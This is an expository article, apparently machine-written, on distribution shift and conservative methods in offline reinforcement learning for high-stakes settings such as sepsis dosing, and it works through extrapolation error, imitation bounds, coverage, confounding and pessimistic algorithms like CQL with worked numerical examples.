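# Distribution shift and conservative policies in reinforcement learning for high-stakes physical and health settings

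## Learned policies and what changes when they are used

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision affects the next situation. It produces a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each situation. A policy might set the dose of a drug every few hours, adjust the pumps of a cooling plant, or decide which travellers get one of a limited number of tests. A learning algorithm finds the policy by comparing the results of many decisions, which can come from past records, a simulator or the live system.

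Training on records or in simulators avoids trial and error on patients and machines. But the new policy usually decides differently from the people or controllers that produced the training data, so it can reach situations that the data cover poorly or not at all. Distribution shift is a difference between the states, actions or dynamics (how the system responds to an action) in the training data and those the policy encounters in use.

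### Basic terms and a dosing example

Clinicians who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often have to decide how much to give of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Suppose a clinician reviews each patient every four hours and chooses among five doses, from dose 1 (little or none) to dose 5 (the highest). Suppose the hospital's records for patients in a certain condition contain four thousand uses of dose 2, the usual choice, and six of dose 5. These counts are invented, but the example simplifies a common research problem. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) uses the same four-hour interval and includes decisions about both vasopressors and intravenous fluids. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) uses five levels of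 each, which makes 25 possible treatments.

The state describes the patient at the moment of decision, for instance sₜ = (blood pressure, heart rate, current dose), where t counts the four-hour periods. The action aₜ ∈ {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is the dose that the clinician or the policy picks. The reward rₜ = r(sₜ, aₜ) is a number that scores the result, and the system's designers have to choose the function r. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* uses a simple reward that is 0 at every step until the last, when it is +1 if the patient lives and −1 if the patient dies.

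A policy, π(a | s), assigns a probability to each action a in each state s. The clinicians whose decisions appear in the records also had a policy, even if nobody wrote it down. It is called the behaviour policy, and in the example it assigns nearly all the probability to dose 2 and almost none to dose 5.

With a reward that arrives only at the end of the stay, an algorithm needs some way to credit a dose on Monday for an outcome on Friday. The Q-value does this. It is the expected total future reward of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards:

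Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

Here E is the average over all the ways things could go, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare discounting by γ to looking about 1/(1 − γ) decisions ahead. For a γ of 0.99, that is 100 decisions, or a little under 17 days with one decision every four hours.

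Algorithms seldom add up that long sum directly. They rely on the fact that the Q-value now equals the reward now plus the discounted Q-value one step later. The Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, turns this into a rule for revising estimates. In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, it reads:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available there. Say that a patient receives dose 2, the reward is 0, and four hours later the best of the five current estimates is 0.60. With γ = 0.99, the update moves the estimate for dose 2 towards 0.594. Many passes through the records carry the final outcome back, step by step, to the decisions that came before it, and the finished policy takes the dose with the highest Q-value in each state. One detail matters for everything that follows. The maximum ranges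 over all five doses, including dose 5, whatever the clinician actually gave.

The update also assumes the Markov property, which means that the state includes all past information relevant to predicting the future. Hospital records rarely satisfy this assumption fully, because clinicians notice things at the bedside that nobody enters into the record.

### Records, simulators and live systems

In online reinforcement learning, the algorithm acts on the system, observes the result, revises its policy and acts again. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline setting as one in which the algorithm receives a fixed set of recorded transitions and has no contact with the system until training is over. A large family of "off-policy" methods falls between the two, reusing data from earlier policies while continuing to collect more. These methods can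 also run on a fixed data set, but not all of them work well that way.

Learning on the live system is feasible where a single mistake does little harm. Gazi and colleagues describe HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that suggests that people go for a walk. One ill-timed suggestion does no great harm, though enough of them may lead someone to delete the app, which also stops the learning. Mistakes with vasopressors can do much more harm. Levine and colleagues observe that clinicians would find it hard to treat patients even with a fully trained policy, and they rule out using a partly trained one.

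A simulator computes the next state for any action, so a policy can make unlimited mistakes in it while training. Gazi and colleagues cite a policy that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo after training entirely in simulation, with no further learning once it raced. That case suits the approach because the policy trained and raced in the same game. No simulator reproduces a patient so exactly. Researchers can instead fit a model of patients' responses to past records and let the policy practise in it, an approach that *ALPACA* (2026), which presents a simulated environment for Alzheimer's treatment, describes for medicine generally. But such a simulator has the same gaps as its records. In the dosing example, the simulated effect of dose 5 would rest on the same six patients.

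Learning directly from the records needs neither a simulator nor an experiment. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising among the applications where fresh data are expensive, risky or slow to gather. But the algorithm cannot try any actions itself, so if the records contain no trace of a better treatment, it may have no way of finding one. If they contain only a trace, it has to work out what would have happened to these patients under a different dose. Levine and colleagues regard such "what if" questions as the core of the offline problem, since a policy can improve on the recorded decisions only by departing from them. Each departure also moves the policy towards decisions for which the records contain less evidence.

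### Four kinds of shift

An action shift occurs when the learned policy picks actions that were rare under the behaviour policy. For example, it might prefer dose 5, which clinicians gave in only six cases, over their usual dose, which they gave in thousands. Dose 5 is an out-of-distribution action, meaning one that the data rarely or never contain for the current state.

Real data show the same pattern. In the sepsis records of *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications*, the most common of the 25 treatments made up 27.1% of decisions and the least common 1.9%. These shares are averages over all patients, but the evidence for a treatment in a particular state depends on the number of cases in that state. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) reports such counts. In the 100 states where clinicians had least often chosen the learned policy's preferred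 action, that action accounted for 1.5% of recorded choices, or 6.4 observations per state, against 35.7% and 154.5 observations for the clinicians' most frequent choice. The learned policy also tended to recommend more vasopressor than common practice. Zhao (2026) concludes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that even millions of records can hold almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state.

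A state shift occurs when the policy's actions bring the patient or plant into conditions that are rare in the records. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, point out that actions well within the data can still produce a course of illness outside it. For example, many patients on record may have received dose 4 for one four-hour period, but none for three days in a row.

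Levine and colleagues use an imitation policy to show how much damage distribution shift can do. Suppose that the training data give the correct action in every recorded state, and that the policy errs with probability ε in states of that kind. Over H decisions, the best general bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε rather than Hε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the error rate ε no longer holds and more mistakes follow. For decisions made every four hours over three days, H is 18. If ε is 1%, Hε is 0.18 mistakes and H²ε is 3.24. These are worst-case growth rates, not forecasts, but they explain why a small error rate on held-out records is weak reassurance. The bound returns to Hε if the training data come from the states that the learned policy itself visits, but an offline learner cannot collect such data.

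Competent clinicians and plant operators make the problem worse in one respect, because they avoid dangerous states and their records therefore contain little about what happens there or how to get out. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, note that most patients in clinical data receive adequate support and remain stable, so cases of insufficient treatment are scarce.

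A population shift is a change in the patients or the plant, and it would occur even if the policy copied the old decisions exactly. Zhao warns that a treatment policy that works in one hospital may fail in another with different staffing or documentation habits. HeartSteps was deployed first with sedentary adults in the American Midwest, then twice with adults with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and later with adults with obesity in the Southwest. Gazi and colleagues consider such changes between deployments a persistent obstacle to using reinforcement learning with people, because the relations between action, state and reward may change with the participants. A clogged filter or a new pump would be an equivalent change in a cooling plant.

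The simulation gap is the difference between a simulator and the real system. An engineer may have left out friction or a delay in a valve, for example. Zhao remarks that even detailed simulators of hospital operations may omit how an organisation responds to a new policy. Tumay and colleagues add that a simulator fitted to records is more accurate in some regions of the data than in others. A policy trained to maximise reward in such a simulator may earn high rewards in regions where the simulator is wrong.

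The four shifts call for different checks. An action shift can be detected before deployment by counting how often clinicians chose what the policy now recommends. Detecting a state shift requires forecasting where the policy will lead, and the forecast becomes less reliable outside the data. Detecting a population shift requires data from the new site, and measuring the simulation gap requires measurements on the real system. Levine and colleagues show that, for algorithms that learn Q-values, state shift causes harm only when the policy is used, whereas action shift also corrupts training, because the Bellman update uses estimates for actions with little or no data and tends to select the overestimated ones.

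### What high stakes change

All of this can happen in a video game, where it matters little. Wanjari (2026) explains in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* that a simulation restarts after a virtual car crashes, whereas in surgery or intensive care one exploratory action may wreck equipment or kill a patient.

Trials are costly and dangerous, so there are few of them. Gazi and colleagues note that an algorithm with good long-run guarantees may still perform very poorly at the start, when it has little data. This matters more in a clinic than in a game, because the first patients receive worse treatment even if the algorithm performs well on average.

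How much caution a policy needs depends on whether its mistakes can be undone. According to Zhao, a cheap text message may justify careful learning on the live system, while a drug or a device may require prior evidence and close oversight. Allocating scarce resources is an intermediate case, because a refusal may be reversible for one person, but repeated refusals over months may add up to lasting inequity. Zhao also doubts that limiting average harm is enough when a single rare violation is severe.

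An online learner that overrates dose 5 will try it, see the result and lower the estimate. An offline learner keeps the mistaken estimate until somebody uses the policy. Researchers can try to catch the mistake beforehand through off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would do from data that another policy produced. But the evaluation draws on the same kind of records, and for dose 5 it may have only the same six patients. Zhao also observes that the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that the record captures only in part, so poor results under a high dose may reflect the illness rather than the drug. In Zhao's view, the further a policy departs from the behaviour policy, the more of the proposed intervention remains untested.

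### Responses and kinds of evidence

Researchers have addressed distribution shift in three main ways. The first is to stay near the data. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups together methods that do this by tying the learned policy to the behaviour policy, which in the example would almost rule out dose 5. The second, known as pessimism or conservatism, is to penalise uncertainty. This leaves dose 5 available but gives it a cautious estimate, which is lower when there is less evidence. The third is to exclude states, either by rejecting policies likely to leave the region covered by the recorded data, as Yan and colleagues do, or by keeping the system inside a safe set of states, from which the controller can keep respecting its safety limits.

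Each has a cost. Levine and colleagues caution that the behaviour policy, and everything close to it, may be much worse than the best policy that the data could support. Nor does a cautious method prove its own worth, and Zhao is blunt that conservatism in an algorithm is no certificate of clinical safety. Zhao's narrative review arranges the evidence for health care as a ladder, which starts with whether the decision problem makes clinical sense and ends with monitoring after launch. A high score on historical data belongs on the lower rungs. If the evidence is sorted by where it comes from, with machines and plants added, the questions look like this:

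| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Under which assumptions does a policy's shortfall or risk stay within a bound? | Whether a given hospital or plant meets the assumptions |
| Experiments in simulators | Does one method beat another where researchers can observe the result of any action? | The size of the simulation gap |
| Tests on machines | Does the policy cope with real physics, noise and delay? | Conditions outside the test |
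| Industrial plants | Does the policy respect limits and improve performance in daily operation? | Other plants, and what the old controller would have achieved |
| Patient records | How well would the policy do, according to off-policy evaluation? | Whether patients would in fact fare better |
| Audits of patient-record studies | Does the estimate hold up under other data, rewards or methods of evaluation? | Whether patients would in fact fare better |
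| Trials and field programmes | Do people fare better under the policy than under the alternative? | Other places and later years |

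## Theory: why value estimates fail outside the data

The Bellman update requires a value for every dose in the next state, including doses that clinicians rarely gave in that state. Theory can describe the effects of errors in those values and estimate how much data it would take to get them right.

### Extrapolation error

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that an algorithm gives to actions missing from its data. The paper traces this error to three causes. If the records contain no case of dose 5 in some state, its estimated value depends entirely on how a neural network generalizes from similar cases. If they contain only a few, the outcomes of those few may not be typical. Even with plenty of cases, training weights every recorded decision equally, so the network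 may fit the common dose 2 closely but fit the dose that the new policy prefers badly.

An estimate from only six patients can be misleading by chance. Suppose that 80% of patients survive after dose 2 and 70% after dose 5. With rewards of +1 for survival and −1 for death, the true values are 0.6 and 0.4. With four thousand records, the estimate for dose 2 is accurate to within a few hundredths. The estimate for dose 5 is 0.67 if five of its six patients survive and 1.0 if all six do. The chance that at least five survive is 42%, so the worse dose looks better in about two of every five such states.

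Even if these errors are as often too low as too high, the update tends to overestimate values because it uses the highest estimate, which is likely to be one that erred upwards. If five doses are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will on average be about 0.12 above the true value. With the 25 treatments in the sepsis studies, it will be about 0.20 above. *ADDQ* (2025) proves for a simple decision problem that the overestimate grows with the variance of the outcomes and the number of actions.

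Some overestimation remains even if the errors cancel exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that, for m equally good actions whose errors sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For the five doses, this lower bound is 0.05, which occurs when four estimates are 0.05 too high and the fifth is 0.2 too low.

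The update then copies the error to earlier states. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write this as

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · maxₐ′ E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)]

where ζₖ is the total error after k rounds of updating and δₖ is the error that the latest round adds. Training never directly reduces δₖ for actions outside the data, so it can stay large there. If each of ten successive steps adds an overestimate of 0.12 and there is no discounting, the value at the first step is about 1.2 too high. No true value in the sepsis example can exceed 1, so a simple range check might catch an error of that size. It would miss an error of 0.12 at a single step, which can be enough to change the choice of dose.

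An agent learning online would discover that it had overrated an action the next time it tried that action. Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this feedback matters by training two copies of one algorithm on identical data from a simulated hopping robot. One copy chose the actions that produced the data, while the other only learned from them and did much worse in every run. More data of the same kind may not help. When Kumar and colleagues enlarged a fixed set of expert data for a simulated running robot, the learned policy still earned negative returns while its Q-values were large and positive.

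Double Q-learning is a standard remedy for the bias of the maximum. It uses one estimate to select the action and another to supply its value. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), the method's usual neural-network version removes only part of the bias. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* reports that research on treatment policies has relied almost exclusively on double Q-learning and related methods, and warns that they can still overrate unseen treatments and select unsafe ones. Both estimates must come from the same patient records, so using a second one does not add any patient data.

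### Compounding error

A policy that merely copies clinicians takes no maximum over values, but it can still drift, and the worst-case bound on its mistakes is the H²ε already mentioned. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived this bound, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it for costs between 0 and 1 per decision:

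J(π) ≤ J(π*) + H²ε

Here J is the expected total cost over H decisions, π* is the expert's policy, and ε is the imitator's average error rate in the states the expert visits.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. Suppose that the imitator errs with probability ε at each decision, and that after its first error it never finds its way back and pays the full cost every time. An error at the first decision then costs H, an error at the second costs H − 1, and so on. Weighting each cost by its probability gives

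Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1)

With an error rate of 1% at each of 18 decisions, the sum is about 1.6, about half the bound of 3.24. An error rate of 18% at the first decision and zero afterwards gives the same 1% average on past records, but the sum is 0.18 × 18 = 3.24, the full bound. If the 18% falls on the last decision instead, the average is still 1%, but the sum is only 0.18.

The harm from a wrong action also depends on whether the system can recover. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound, J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uHε, in which ε is the error rate in the states that the learned policy itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It may be 1 or 2 for a low dose that can be corrected at the next review, but it can be as large as H for an irreversible injury, which makes the bound quadratic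 in H again.

No imitation algorithm can keep its shortfall from growing quadratically with the number of decisions, H, on every problem. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, with |S| states and N recorded courses of treatment, every algorithm falls short of the expert on some problem by an amount of order |S|H²/N, even if it can ask the expert for advice in the states it visits. If the number of decisions doubles, the algorithm then needs four times as many records to keep the same shortfall.

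Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, such as a valve position or an infusion rate. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which smooth policies multiply an early error by 17/16 per step until it reaches a fixed ceiling. If the error stays below the ceiling, it grows by a factor of about 2.6 over 18 decisions and about 380 over 100.

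### Measuring coverage

Both mechanisms do their damage where the data are thin. Theorists usually express coverage by the concentrability coefficient, which Dylan Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, define as the smallest constant C such that

ν(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C for every state s, action a and reachable distribution ν

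Here μ(s, a) is the probability of the state-action pair (s, a) in the data, and ν(s, a) is its probability at some step under some policy. The dosing state has 4,006 records for doses 2 and 5, and six of them are for dose 5. Counting only these records, a policy that always gives dose 5 in this state has a ratio ν/μ of about 668 if it reaches the state as often as the clinicians did. If the records contained no case of dose 5 in this state, C would be infinite.

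The coefficient grows quickly with the length of the decision sequence. Suppose clinicians chose dose 4 at each review with probability one half, which is good coverage for a single decision. Three uninterrupted days of dose 4 would still occur in only about one in 262,000 courses.

A bound by Kumar and colleagues multiplies the average error on the training data by a version of this coefficient, so it can allow a large error in use even when the training error is small. Their version equals 1 when the learned policy is the one that produced the data.

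Statisticians who study treatment rules have a related requirement, called positivity, that every action has some chance of occurring given any patient history. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, note that care records often violate it because guidelines and physicians' preferences rule out some treatments. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) uses the term all-policy concentrability for the requirement that the data cover every candidate policy, which for a hospital would include policies no clinician would follow.

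### How many records are enough

A patient's condition can take far more forms than any archive contains, so algorithms estimate Q-values with a family of functions, such as linear formulas or neural networks. Realizability means that the family contains the true Q-values. Bellman completeness means that applying the Bellman update to any function in the family gives another function in the family. Foster and colleagues report that concentrability and completeness together suffice for learning from a number of records that grows only polynomially with C and the horizon. But completeness is hard to secure, because adding a single function can break it, even though a richer family is more likely to contain the true Q-values.

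Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, asked whether realizability could do the job without completeness. They assumed that the Q-values of every policy are exact linear functions of d known features, and that the data cover all d directions as evenly as possible. For a single decision, ordinary regression works well under these assumptions. Over H decisions, any algorithm needs a number of samples of order

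(d/2)^H

to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9. For ten features and 18 decisions this is 5¹⁸, or nearly four trillion, leaving aside a constant factor.

The proof uses a state that is missing from the data at every step. Its features combine those of the recorded states, as if each recorded patient had one abnormal measurement and the policy led to patients with several. Because values are linear in the features, the missing state's value is √(d/2) times that of a recorded state, where d is the number of features, and any estimation error is multiplied by the same factor. With ten features, the factor is about 2.2 per step and almost two million over 18 steps. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of records, so offsetting this growth takes trillions of records.

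Wang and colleagues also identify two conditions that each avoid this problem. Either the policy under evaluation satisfies a form of completeness, or the shift is small enough. They measure the shift by a factor at each step, and these factors multiply. Over 18 steps, a factor of 1.1 per step grows to 5.6, and a factor of 1.5 grows to nearly 1,500.

Their coverage condition concerned features, so it allowed whole states to be missing from the data. Foster and colleagues ruled this out by requiring concentrability, with C no greater than 16. They also assumed realizability for every policy, only two actions and only two candidate value functions. Even then, any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples fails on some problem with at most S states. Since S can be arbitrarily large, the number of samples needed has no upper limit. For example, thirty measurements with ten levels each give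 10³⁰ states, for which the bound is about ten billion samples.

The difficulty here comes from surplus data. The records include states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the states that matter. Real records come from real decisions, so Foster and colleagues proved a second theorem for data that a policy or a mixture of policies could have produced. The required number of samples is then at least of the order of the smallest of three quantities:

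S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ))

The data requirement thus grows either with the number of states or exponentially with C or the horizon.

### The simulation lemma

Planning in a simulator is subject to similar errors. Even Q-learning on a table of records amounts to planning in a model. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that it converges to the correct values for a model whose next-state probabilities are the frequencies in the data, rather than for the real system. If all six patients on dose 5 in the data stabilised, everyone on dose 5 stabilises in that model.

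The simulation lemma bounds the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality. Suppose that the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the model's next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε_P in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. For any policy π and state s,

|V̂^π(s) − V^π(s)| ≤ γε_P / (2(1 − γ)²)

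where V^π is the policy's expected total reward in the real system and V̂^π is the same quantity in the model. The proof replaces the model with reality one step at a time. A wrong prediction for one step shifts the expected value of the next state by at most ε_P/2 times the range of possible values, which is 1/(1 − γ). The same thing can happen at every later step, and summing over those steps gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

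A model that misplaces 1% of the probability has an ε_P of 0.02. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 on a scale from 0 to 100, which guarantees almost nothing. The bound is tighter in the sepsis example because the only reward comes at the end. Over 18 undiscounted steps, the value can be wrong by at most 18 × 0.02 = 0.36, or 18 percentage points of survival.

Fujimoto and colleagues give an exact equation that weights each error in the model by how often the policy reaches that state and action. A good average fit to the records is therefore weak evidence for a policy that reaches states and actions outside them. In one example, Zhang and colleagues derive an error bound for each patient history and treatment. Where data are scarce, the bound can rise to 2, the largest possible L1 distance, and it then rules nothing out.

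### Hidden causes of treatment and outcome

More records bring a fitted model closer to reality only if they reflect what the treatment does. Under hidden confounding they do not, because something missing from the record, such as how ill a patient looks at the bedside, influences both the dose and the outcome.

Let u stand for the hidden condition and Y for the outcome. The records yield the first of these averages, but a new policy needs the second:

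E[Y | s, a] = Σᵤ P(u | s, a) · E[Y | s, a, u]

E[Y | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ P(u | s) · E[Y | s, a, u]

The notation do(a) means that someone sets the dose without regard to u. The two averages differ only in their weights. In the records, patients on a high dose are sicker than others with the same recorded state.

Suppose that half the patients in one recorded state are sicker than they appear on paper. Clinicians give a high dose to 80% of the sicker half and to 20% of the others. In this invented case, survival is as follows:

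| Patients | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Less ill half | 85% | 95% |
| Sicker half | 40% | 50% |
| Average in the records | 76% | 59% |
| Average if everyone received that dose | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The high dose raises survival by 10 points in both groups, yet in the records it appears to lower survival by 17 points. A hundred times as many records would make the margin of error ten times narrower, but the estimate would still be centered on the wrong figure. Another hospital with no hidden cause, where the true survival rates are 76% on the low dose and 59% on the high dose, would produce the same records. No algorithm can determine from those records which hospital produced them, although the better dose differs between the two.

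Good coverage does not prevent this problem. Each dose accounts for half the decisions in this state, so C can be as low as 2, and a penalty on rare actions would have almost no effect. Recording the missing sign would solve the problem. Assigning doses at random would too, because P(u | s, a) would then equal P(u | s). A patient's earlier history may also reveal part of u. Zhang and colleagues let their policy use the full history because clinicians often do, whereas many offline methods use only the current state.

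### Worst cases and actual sites

A lower bound shows that every algorithm fails on some problem, but not that sepsis care or a cooling plant is such a problem. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that, in the example Ross and Bagnell used to demonstrate quadratic growth, an imitator trained on a single expert run does as well as the expert. Wang and colleagues had to design a state whose value is a fixed multiple of the others at every step, and their theorem does not show whether blood pressure or coolant temperature behaves like that. The constants in such results are also often unspecified, so a figure like four trillion illustrates how fast the requirement grows but cannot be used as a study's sample size.

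Upper bounds apply to every problem that meets their assumptions, but a hospital can check few of those assumptions. It can count how often its clinicians chose each dose, but to compute C it would also need to know how often each candidate policy would reach each state, which depends on the dynamics it is trying to learn. It also cannot rule out a hidden cause from its records. An industrial plant is sometimes easier to examine, because an engineer can set a valve slightly wrong and time the return to normal to estimate how much one mistake worsens performance, whereas a hospital cannot run the same test with an overdose.

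## Theory: what pessimism guarantees and what it costs

An algorithm that chooses the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick actions whose few recorded cases happened to go well. Pessimistic methods lower each estimate by a penalty that is larger when there is less evidence, then choose the action with the highest result. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, online algorithms often raise the estimates of rarely tried actions instead, so that the agent tries them and learns from the results, which an offline learner cannot do.

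### Lower confidence bounds

The simplest pessimistic rule gives each action a the score

score(a) = r̂(a) − c/√n(a)

where r̂(a) is the average recorded outcome, n(a) is the number of cases, and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a hospital rates each patient's recovery from 0 to 1, and c is 0.5. A dose that averages 0.80 over 900 cases scores 0.80 − 0.5/30 = 0.78. A dose that averages 0.95 over four cases scores 0.95 − 0.5/2 = 0.70, so the well-tried dose wins. If the rarer dose kept its average, it would overtake at ten cases.

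The score is a lower confidence bound if c is large enough that the true average is unlikely to lie below it. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, take c from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of bounded outcomes strays from its true mean:

c = √(log(2|A|/δ)/2)

Here |A| is the number of actions and δ is the accepted chance that any estimate is off by more than its penalty. With five doses and a δ of 5%, c is about 1.63. The rarer dose would then need 64 cases instead of ten, so the milder penalty in the example has no useful guarantee.

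Hoeffding's inequality allows for outcomes that vary over their whole possible range. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) considers the resulting penalty overly pessimistic and prefers a Bernstein penalty, which uses the variance of the outcomes. If recovery scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the Bernstein penalty can be several times smaller. But four cases give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, so the penalty shrinks mostly for actions with more data.

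A short argument shows what the penalty achieves. Write b(a) for the penalty on action a, and suppose that every estimate lies within its penalty of the true mean r(a). If â is the action with the highest score, then for any other action a

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a) − b(a) ≥ r(a) − 2b(a)

The first step holds because no score exceeds the action's true value, the second because â has the highest score, and the third because r̂(a) is at most b(a) too low. The resulting bound does not depend on the penalty of the chosen action. With a c of 1.63, the dose with 900 cases has a penalty of 0.054, so the chosen dose is at most 0.11 worse than that dose, however little data there is on the others. A rule that picks the dose with the highest average can lose up to b(a) + b(â), and b(â) is 0.81 if it picks the dose with four cases.

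Rashidinejad and colleagues give an example in which choosing the action with the highest average reward in the data fails badly. One action always pays 0.5, while each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the data contain one trial of each of ten inferior actions, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them paid 1. The rule then selects an inferior action over the better one, even if the better one appears thousands of times.

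### Guarantees for sequences of decisions

The concentrability coefficient in the previous section is a worst case over all policies. Rashidinejad and colleagues need the coefficient only for the policy that the learned policy is compared with. In the dosing state with 4,006 records, the coefficient is about 668 for a policy that always gives dose 5, but only 1.0015 for one that always gives dose 2. A pessimistic learner can therefore have a good guarantee relative to the second policy even when it has almost none relative to the first.

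For a single decision, the guarantee depends on N/C, where N is the number of records and C is the coefficient of the best action. This ratio is the expected number of records of that action. With 4,000 records of five doses and outcomes scored from 0 to 1, if the best dose accounts for half of the records, a pessimistic choice is at most 0.10 worse than the best dose with a probability of at least 90%. If the best dose accounts for 1%, the same formula allows a loss of 0.73, so it guarantees little.

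Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the argument to sequences. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last decision and works backwards. At each decision it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty Γ, cuts the result off at the limits of what is possible, and takes the best action. If Γ exceeds the estimation error in every state and action at every step, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

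V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2 · Σₕ E_π*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)]

where V* is the value of the best policy π*, and h counts the decisions. The expectation follows the path of the best policy, so gaps in the data elsewhere do not matter. If the penalty on that path averages 0.01 in survival probability, the loss over 18 decisions is at most 36 percentage points. A hundred times as many records would reduce this to about 3.6 points, because Γ typically falls with the square root of the number of records.

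Jin and colleagues show that part of an offline policy's loss, which they call spurious correlation, arises because the errors and the choice of action come from the same records. The penalty removes this part. The rest comes from uncertainty about the best policy's path, which they prove no algorithm can avoid in general. The learned policy may still be much better than the behaviour policy. If clinicians treated many patients badly and some well, for example, the bound would depend only on the records along the good course of treatment.

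The split holds for any system with the Markov property, and so does the bound if Γ covers the error. Jin and colleagues construct such a penalty, and prove that the remaining loss is unavoidable, for linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. This assumption is stronger than the assumption of linear Q-values under which Wang, Foster and Kakade proved their exponential lower bound, and it ensures Bellman completeness. Even here, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of order dH, or 180 for ten features and 18 decisions, before constants and logarithms. In Rashidinejad and colleagues' results for discounted problems, the corresponding gap is a factor of 10,000 in the number of records when γ is 0.99. "Minimax optimal" therefore describes how the error scales with the amount of data, and a minimax optimal method may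 still need more records than a hospital has.

### Conservative Q-Learning

A neural network that generalizes across patients has no simple count for each state and action. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses action probabilities instead. For each state, it minimises

α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_β[(Q(s, a) − y(s, a))²]

Here β(a | s) is the behaviour policy, μ(a | s) gives the new policy's action probabilities, y is the target of the ordinary Bellman update, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term lowers the values of actions that the new policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. The second keeps the values near their targets.

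In a table, where each Q-value can change separately, the minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

αμ(a | s) − αβ(a | s) + β(a | s) · (Q(s, a) − y(s, a)) = 0

Dividing by β gives the update

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) − α · (μ(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1)

Suppose that clinicians give dose 5 in 5% of cases and dose 2 in the other 95%, that the new policy gives each dose half the time, and that α is 0.1. The update lowers the value of dose 5 by 0.1 × (0.5/0.05 − 1) = 0.9. For dose 2 the ratio is 0.5/0.95, which is below 1, so the update raises its value by 0.047.

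CQL therefore does not give a lower bound on every Q-value, and the values of common actions may be too high. The bound applies to the state's value under the new policy, that is, to the average of the Q-values weighted by μ. The average deduction is

α · Σₐ μ(a | s) · (μ(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1) = α · Σₐ (μ(a | s) − β(a | s))²/β(a | s)

which is never negative. In the example it is half of 0.9 minus half of 0.047, or 0.43. It is zero only if the new policy matches the clinicians. With finite data, α must also be large enough to outweigh sampling error. A stricter variant omits the term that raises recorded actions and bounds every Q-value. It would deduct 1.0 from dose 5 and 0.053 from dose 2.

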